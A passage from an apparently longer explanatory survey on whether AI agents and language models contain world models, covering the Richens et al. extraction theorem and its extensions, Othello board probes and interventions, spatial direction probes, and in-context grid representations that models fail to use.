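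The notes are useful to a researcher without access to the activations because she can read the state directly. They meet part of Marcus's definition, since they persist and the model can update them, but they aren't internal. A right answer that follows correct notes doesn't show that the network could have tracked the boxes without them.

It also doesn't show that the answer depends on the notes. The pulley models were free to reason step by step, and in one case GPT-4 correctly chose the working system but said it had "more pulleys", when both systems had three. If the operator lets the researcher edit the model's text, she can test whether the answer depends on the notes by moving the apple from Box 2 to Box 1 in them and letting the model continue. If the next move empties Box 2 into Box 3 and the model leaves the apple in Box 1, it is relying on the notes. If it moves the apple to Box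 3, it has gone back to the original description or kept track of the apple in some other way.

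## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

A researcher can ask a model what is true, as in the tests with boxes and pulleys, or watch what it chooses. Someone who wants to win but turns down an even bet on red probably thinks red is less likely than not, and their answers to a series of bets at different odds would show roughly how likely they think it is. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that pursue goals. It proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent are enough to calculate how its environment responds to actions.

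Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from the policy and the goal.

### The setting and the error bound

The environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), which the researcher doesn't know. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these transition probabilities with a bounded error.

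A goal is a condition on states and actions that the agent must satisfy now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and an agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail, so an observer can infer something about the odds of a successful repair from its choice. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

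The agent's policy gives one definite action for each history and goal. It may fall short of the best possible policy, but only by a limited amount:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best policy achieves the goal)

for every goal of depth up to n. With δ = 0.5, for instance, the agent must succeed at least half as often as the best policy. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. It guarantees an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with an error of at most

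|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. For any δ below 1, the researcher can make the estimate as accurate as they like by using deep enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose an action breaks a machine one time in a thousand. Even for a perfect agent, the bound on the error at a depth of 201 is about 0.003, three times the true probability. An agent could therefore choose perfectly at that depth without representing that the machine can break.

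### Ten pulls of a lever

Suppose a robot can open a door by pulling a lever, which works with probability p = 0.3. The door closes again after each attempt. To estimate p, the researcher does the following:

1. She chooses a number of tries, here 10.
2. She gives the robot an either-or goal. It can step left and then pull the lever 10 times with the door opening at most k times, or step right and then pull it 10 times with the door opening more than k times.
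3. She records only the first step, which shows which option the robot has chosen.
4. She repeats this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the robot steps left.
5. She divides that k by 10 to estimate p.

To recover the whole model, she would do the same for every combination of state, action and next state.

After its first step, the robot can't improve its chances. It has to pull the lever 10 times, and there is no time limit on getting back to it between pulls. The best possible probability of success therefore comes straight from the binomial distribution:

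| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The better choice switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.3. A perfect robot would switch at the same point for any p between about 0.26 and 0.355. The theorem's bound is looser, allowing an error of 0.145 for this goal, which has a depth of 21 (one subgoal for the first step and two for each pull). Richens and colleagues' pseudocode subtracts a half from k before dividing, which would give 0.25, a value outside the possible range. Subtracting the half makes little difference when there are many tries.

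A less capable robot's choices give a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.2, it would still have to switch at k = 3, because every other choice in the table would perform too poorly. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that no such procedure exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If a robot has to reach a state with its next move, it only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. That action could be the best one whether its chance of success is 90% or 9%. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. So even optimal choices place no bounds on any single transition probability.

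Such choices can still rank the actions, so they contain some information about the world, but a ranking isn't enough to simulate the environment. The goals with the lever reveal a number because they compare two outcomes of the same action, with k as an adjustable dividing line.

### Experiments with random environments

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from records of random movement, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length of record. They used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

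| Steps in the record | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The estimates derived from the better-trained agents' choices were still fairly accurate. The error also fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed below 4%, much as the bound would suggest.

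However, these agents had explicit world models. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its record and used them to calculate its choices. The extraction program was given only the choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained only by reward, with no component for predicting transitions, would become capable enough for the theorem to apply.

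Most of the error in the table probably comes from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action comes up 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained at a depth of 600.

### Randomised choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The researcher now looks for the point at which the robot becomes more likely to step left than right. With N tries, the error is at most

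√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For p = 0.3 and 1,000 tries, the guarantees compare as follows:

| δ | Deterministic agent | Randomised agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 0.45 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | none |

The new bound requires δ to be below 0.5. A robot that chooses its first step by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, whatever p is, and its choices contain no information about p.

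Cifuentes also showed that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully observe the state. It holds even for a robot that can't see at all, because the goals have no time limit and a blind robot that moves at random will eventually pull the lever often enough. Only the robot's first step has to be right, and to choose it the robot needs to know p. The goals in the proof therefore test whether the agent knows the odds, and hardly test whether it can find its way around.

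Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and discusses its limits. The goals still refer to the true states, so a blind robot could achieve a goal without knowing it had done so. If the goals referred instead to what the robot observes, the robot might not need the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time could also make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also improves the method by shortening the goals. Written out in full, the goal "at most 3 openings in 10 pulls" can be met by any of 176 sequences of successes and failures, and "more than 3" by any of 848. Cifuentes instead has the agent choose between just two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. With p = 0.3, the robot should prefer three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but one success to four failures in a row (0.240). If the agent is perfect, these two choices show that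 p is between 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than ten pulls gave. For a deterministic agent with δ below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

But long runs almost never happen. The probability of 100 failures in a row is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the agent has to choose correctly between that outcome and another that is about as unlikely. An agent that ignores such unlikely goals would not meet the requirement, however well it understood the lever. With the original goals, the better option always has at least a 50% chance of success.

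### Two earlier theorems

The claim that good control requires a model is much older. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem about regulators, devices that keep a system in a desired condition. They wrote that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning it has the same structure. They concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The standard objection, which Richens and colleagues make citing a 2021 discussion by Wentworth, is that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, such a regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. This pattern of responses then counts as the model even if the response to every state is the same, so a bolt that keeps a door shut in every wind would count as a model of the wind.

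Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents facing changes in the environment rather than new goals. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment, and must assess their risk without first learning from new cases. They proved that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes, its decisions almost always determine an approximate model of what causes what. Their procedure mixes different changes in varying proportions and looks for the point at which the best decision switches. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, whereas the 2025 theorem covers actions that do. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust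 to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If one part of the state affects another at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which affects which, but it needs to know this once someone interferes with one of them.

### What "contain" means

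A policy specifies what an agent would do for every goal after every history. The theorem shows that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the policy. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses those probabilities to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. It also doesn't show that a network stores the probabilities in any particular place.

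As k goes from 0 to 10, the robot's first step is to the right for the first three values and to the left for the other eight. A lookup table with those 11 entries would "contain" the estimate of 0.3, although no entry represents a probability. Such a table is still closer to a world model than a stored list of games is to a model of a board, because it could be shortened to a single number, the k at which the choice switches, which gives the estimate of p when divided by 10. Any system that answers correctly for every transition must have equivalent information in some form.

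That information may be hard to find inside the network. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations for all the goals together, but for any one goal they only need to determine the next action. The estimate of p comes from comparing the actions for several goals. A linear probe reads the activations for one input at a time, so it might not detect p.

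The agent may also use different information for different tasks. Suppose a robot has learned the lever's odds well enough to choose its first step, but has a separate habit of pulling any lever three times before looking for another way out. The recovered probability would be accurate but wouldn't predict how long the robot persists at a real door. As with the ship and the map of the Earth, shared mistakes would be better evidence that both tasks use the same information, for example if the robot chose as though p were 0.6 and also persisted at the lever for too long.

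Richens and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations. The challenge is weaker than it looks, because probabilities that someone else can calculate from a policy need not be explicitly represented in the agent. The goals in the proof also prevent the agent from using the world as its own model, since it has to choose before it first pulls the lever. If it could try the lever 100 times and then choose, it could do well without knowing p beforehand.

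The procedure can also reveal an agent's mistaken beliefs if we assume instead that its choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, rather than in the real environment. The procedure then recovers that model with the same error bound. This might be more useful for studying a network that has learned the wrong rules, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a world model.

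### Language models as agents

The theorem's setting resembles the usual formal description of a language-model agent. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent receives an observation and a limited number of past turns, writes a thought and samples an action, and the environment returns the next state according to fixed probabilities. Because the agent samples its actions, Cifuentes's version of the theorem is the relevant one. A researcher who can't see the action probabilities would need many repeated answers near the switching point. The limited history need not be a serious problem, because after its first step the robot only has to keep pulling the lever and doesn't need to remember how often the door has opened.

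The assumptions about the environment are harder to meet. The agent must be able to return to any earlier state, but it can't unsend an email. If text is the world, as in Dubois's definition, no state recurs, because every token makes the text longer. The transition probabilities must also stay fixed, but they may not, because websites and people change over time. A small text game can satisfy all the assumptions, but we can learn little from it about the open-ended tasks people use these agents for.

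A researcher also has to establish that the agent is capable enough. To measure δ, she needs to know how often the best policy would succeed, which depends on the transition probabilities she is trying to find. She can calculate this in an environment she built, but in an unfamiliar one she would have to assume that the agent is capable enough. A poor result would also be ambiguous, because a language model might correctly represent the lever's 30% success rate but make a mistake in comparing the two options. Richens and colleagues accept that their procedure can miss information that an agent has but uses badly, and that a probe might find it.

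Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply the extraction procedure to a language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, but it trains a language model to simulate environments for agents rather than measuring what an agent has already learned. The theorem doesn't imply that the world model should be a separate system. Zhu describes designs with a separate simulator and designs in which one network both simulates the environment and chooses actions.

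Other researchers look for transitions more directly. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) asks language models to predict the next state for each of the 100 transitions in a small grid, with four moves from each of 25 squares. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) trains probes on the activations of a robot-control model with seven billion parameters, to test whether the activations encode how one state leads to the next. The extraction procedure needs neither explicit predictions nor access to activations.

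For a language model, though, there may be little difference between asking for its estimate of p, the probability that a pull produces an opening, and inferring that estimate from its choices. A model that reads "at most 3 openings in 10 pulls, or more than 3" can estimate p, multiply it by 10 and compare the result with 3. Its choice is then an indirect answer to a question about p.

A useful experiment would compare a model's stated probabilities with its actions. The researcher could fine-tune copies of a model on records of levers with different probabilities of working, much as Treutlein and colleagues did with biased coins. She could then ask each copy for the probability, offer it the either-or goals, and count how often it pulls a lever that doesn't work before trying another way out. She should also swap the first steps that stand for the two options, in case the model prefers one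 step regardless of the option. If the switching point followed the lever's true probability but the number of pulls did not, the model would have learned the odds without using them to open doors.

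## Comparing behavioural findings with the internals

Stated probabilities and pulls of a lever are both behaviour. For a handful of networks, researchers have also measured the activations, so a verdict based on behaviour can be checked. The table sorts some clear cases by whether the network behaves as if it tracks the state and whether a probe can read that state:

| | Probe can read the state | Probe can't read the state |
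|---|---|---|
| Coherent behaviour | Othello network trained on random games: 0.01% illegal moves, 99.6% of squares read correctly | No firm case. The same network seemed to belong here in 2022, when linear probes misread a fifth of the squares |
| Incoherent behaviour | Open language models that read walks on a 4×4 grid of words: the activations reflect the grid, but only about 40% of answers about it are right | Untrained Othello network: 93.29% illegal moves, and probes find little more than which squares are occupied |

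Behaviour and activations support the same conclusion about each of the two Othello networks. The two kinds of evidence conflict for the language models and for the Manhattan network trained on random walks, which failed half of the compression test although its activations showed where the taxi was. These cases are too few to estimate how often the two kinds of evidence agree, and researchers tend to choose networks in which they expect to find something.

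### Reading the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change squares some distance away.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. The move that the network rated most likely was illegal in 5.17% of cases after training on championship games, and in 0.01% after training on 20 million random games. To test whether memorised games could explain the low error rate, they trained another network on data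 that excluded every game opening with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02% in games it could not have memorised.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates for the best layer of each network:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
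| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. The probe on the untrained network did better, probably because the network's activations retain traces of the input tokens, which name the occupied squares. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour at random would be wrong for half of that 47%, or 23.5%. The linear probes on the trained networks did hardly any better.

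The nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer, so it might have calculated the colours itself from the list of moves. If it could do that, it should also have succeeded on the untrained network, but its error rate there fell only from 26.7% to 25.4%. The trained networks must therefore have supplied most of the information about colour.

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board, and the championship network's 9.4% is about six. This lower accuracy may explain part of the network's bad result on Vafa and colleagues' compression test, but one could not infer from its score of 0.00 that a probe could read about 58 of the 64 squares correctly.

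To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for it. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, which would otherwise have restored some of the original board from earlier moves. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network used the board, because changing one disc affects which other squares are legal, so the network had to combine the altered disc with the rest of the board. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the edit can't simply have made the network recall a different game.

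### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes' failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

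Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "black" would need a positive weight on black's turns and a negative one on white's, but its weight is the same on every turn. A nonlinear probe can identify black discs by combining the activation with information about whose turn it is.

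The linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with at most 75.0% with the old ones and 98.7% for the nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues used the network that had learned from random games and kept its original weights, so only the labels had changed. The accuracy they report for a randomly initialised network, about 35%, is a poor control because always answering "empty" would do better. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is a fairer comparison, and was right 61.8% of the time.

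The linear reading also made interventions simpler. Instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps, they added a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The averages over 1,000 positions were:

| Change to the board | No intervention | Nonlinear method | Adding a vector |
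|---|---|---|---|
| A disc changes colour | 2.723 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| A disc disappears | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so every mistake counts twice. An average of 0.10 therefore means about five wrong moves per 100 positions, compared with 136 without the intervention.

They also found a direction in the activations for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it made the network predict moves largely as if a disc had kept its old colour, with 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 when they did not change the activations.

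### Legal moves before the board

If a network works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the N most likely moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often towards the end of the game. In some positions, the probes did not read the whole board correctly at any layer.

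Simpler rules may be enough late in a game of Othello, such as one that combines "this square is empty" with "my discs surround it". Even a rough rule will often pick a legal move then, because most of the remaining squares become legal as the board fills up. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* reports that a random guess among the empty squares is legal 41% of the time even across histories of 8 to 52 moves.

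Othello's rules suit this kind of shortcut. A square is legal if, in any one of eight directions, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. The network could get every legal move right by using local rules to check each direction separately, without building a representation of the whole board. To apply these rules, it would still need information about which discs are "mine" and which are "yours", so finding local rules doesn't contradict the probe results.

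The timing comparison is slightly biased against the board, because one misread square, even in a far corner, makes the whole board count as unfinished. If a probe read each square with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 right only 53% of the time. But less strict versions of the comparison showed similar trends. The interventions also worked in 1,000 endgames, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network uses its board there too. It probably combines several mechanisms, as the studies of heuristics that Vafa and colleagues cite also suggest, but the experiment doesn't identify the simpler rules.

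Later work repeated the board result in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeded even on a network with one layer. A single layer cannot replay a game move by move, so the network probably estimates the colours from cues such as who played on or near each square. Reading the board accurately with a probe is therefore not evidence that the network follows the game as a person would.

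Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across models, so the board representation is not specific to one architecture. An intervention would give stronger evidence than this matching does about whether the models use the representation.

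### Places and directions in language models

Othello networks are not trained on ordinary text. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover places and dates from general-purpose language models, which was early evidence that the same methods work on such models. But word co-occurrence alone contains some of that information. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that recovered geography from co-occurrence patterns, including that of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

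Tehenan and colleagues studied descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relation from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B almost perfectly. This isn't surprising, because the sentence already contains the word "above". Millière and Buckner compare such cases to throwing block letters into a pond. The pond doesn't represent the word, even though someone with the right equipment might work it out from the ripples.

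The arrangement of the relations is more interesting, because nothing in the spelling of "above" and "below" marks them as opposites. If the model represented them as exact opposites, the angle between the direction for one and the reverse of the other would be zero. At the deepest layer tested, it was 63° for "above" and "below", and 84° for "in front" and "behind". When the researchers projected the activations onto three dimensions, the angles shrank to 12° and 6°. The three dimensions in which the words look like near opposites therefore capture only a small part of how their activations differ.

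They also added the directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 100 of 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

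Even the successes are weaker evidence than the Othello interventions. Adding a vector for "above" may only make the word "above" more likely, without changing any represented position. If the researchers had moved the cup below the table and then asked which object was higher, the model would have had to infer the correct answer from the new position. In Othello, researchers changed one square and measured the effect on others.

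### A grid that the model does not use

In Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, a model has to learn a small world from its prompt. The researchers place unrelated words on a grid and write out a random walk, so that each word is next to the one before it on the grid. As the walk gets longer, neighbouring words come to have similar activations. They measure this with a normalised Dirichlet energy,

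Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs,

where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i. A 4×4 grid has 120 pairs of words, of which 24 are neighbours. If neighbours were no more alike than other pairs, the ratio would be 0.2, so a lower value means that the activations reflect the grid.

They first asked four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, to continue the walk. When the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, the next word was usually a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message, the model had to begin a reply before giving the next word, and it did much worse. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both cases, so the difference in behaviour came from a few intervening tokens, not from a worse representation.

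The next task tested whether the models could use the grid in a new way. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two steps down, and asked for the partner of a new word. On the 4×4 grid, accuracy was around 40% for both one step and two, but a model could do almost as well with little use of the grid. For one step, picking a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. For two steps, the six example pairs and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the other three would also be right 33% of the time.

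Some models scored above 75% on the 4×4 grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but has no causal effect on the response. They also found that the grid was less clear in the activations for words in the example pairs than for the same words in the walk. The models seem to have built the grid while reading the walk but not carried it over to where the task needed it.

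Reasoning models did better on lines of words, but the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 fell sharply on grids. Researchers couldn't see those models' activations, so they asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models often mentioned a grid of the right size, but a model can get the size right without knowing where any word belongs.

### Demonstrations from other grids

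A model may need examples of how to use the grid. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) put up to 32 solved examples before the final problem. Each example had its own arrangement of fruits, walk, pairs and answer, so the model could not copy its answer. The final problem stayed the same, and the rule was to move two steps to the right.

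Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, but the fruits' positions did not become easier to read from the models' activations. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell pairs of neighbouring fruits from other pairs. Its score was how often it ranked a neighbouring pair above another pair, so guessing would give 0.5. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid, the probe scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16 demonstrations.

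With demonstrations in the prompt, the probe found the grid in a different place in the activations. In the final layer, a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations scored only 0.66 on prompts with 16 demonstrations, while a new probe trained on the latter scored 0.74. The researchers propose that the demonstrations move the representation to a place from which later computation can read it. That is plausible, but something else in the longer prompt could have caused both the move and the better answers. Shifting the activations in the same direction without giving demonstrations would test the proposal more directly.

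To measure use, the researchers removed the part of the activations that the probe read, retrained the probe and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large parts in random directions. For Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid, the log probability of the correct answer fell by these amounts:

| | Grid information removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.117 | 0.221 |
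| 16 demonstrations | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Without demonstrations, removing the grid affected the model less than removing something random, as one would expect if the model wasn't using the grid. With 16 demonstrations, removing the grid had the larger effect. The effect of removing the grid, relative to removing something random, grew with demonstrations in all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 sizes and five kinds of graph, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant.

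The increases don't show that demonstrations usually make the models more dependent on the grid, because in 14 of the 15 comparisons most of the change came from the random removals doing less damage. In seven of them, removing the grid information did less damage with demonstrations than without. The results fit the idea that demonstrations make an answer less fragile in general but leave it dependent on the grid. With 16 demonstrations, a new probe still scored 0.68 in the middle layers after the removal, so the removal was incomplete and the test may underestimate how much the models use the grid.

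Accuracy is no clearer as evidence, because a model can also learn a shortcut from the demonstrations. If the answer to each earlier problem was a fruit missing from the pairs, the model can rule out 13 of the 16 fruits and guess among the other three. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. Elimination can't fully explain their accuracy, since their choices among the three remaining fruits were also better than chance. Larger closed models depended more clearly on the walk. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning, and its accuracy dropped noticeably when the researchers shuffled the walk.

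### Heuristics and unused states

Much of the Qwen3 models' improvement came from crossing out fruits, though someone who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the models had learned to navigate the grid. A behavioural control, the shuffled walk, exposed this shortcut. In the Othello endgames, by contrast, the legal moves were right whichever mechanism produced them, and the researchers had to compare layers to find that there might be more than one.

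Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. Language models did much worse after small changes to the stories that left the required inference the same. A test that is valid for children relies on assumptions about how children solve it, and those assumptions may not hold for a network.

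The opposite mistake is to infer from poor answers that a model has no representation of the state. Whether this was a mistake for the grid of words depends on how a world model is defined. The activations come close to satisfying the basic equation that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, but in the task with pairs the grid apparently did not affect the answers. Lepori and colleagues would not count such a representation as a world model, so by their definition it was correct to conclude from the poor answers that the models had none. That conclusion applies only to that prompt, because the same models could continue the walk when it was at the start of their reply.

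A model's supporters could explain away every wrong answer by saying that the model knew the right one but didn't use it. Linguists often explain people's grammatical slips by limits on memory or attention, and Millière and Buckner warn that such explanations need independent evidence, since otherwise they could protect any theory from failure. For the grid, the activations provide some of that evidence, but a probe's success alone isn't enough, because a probe could read most of the board's squares from the untrained Othello network, which had learned nothing about the game.

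Averages can also hide disagreements. Suppose a probe reads the board correctly in 95% of positions and the network's moves are legal in 95%. If both fail in the same positions, the network probably relies on the board that the probe reads. If they fail in different positions, the network is making legal moves where the probe reads the board incorrectly and illegal moves where the probe reads it correctly, so the matching figures would be a coincidence. Researchers who report both measurements should therefore compare them position by position.
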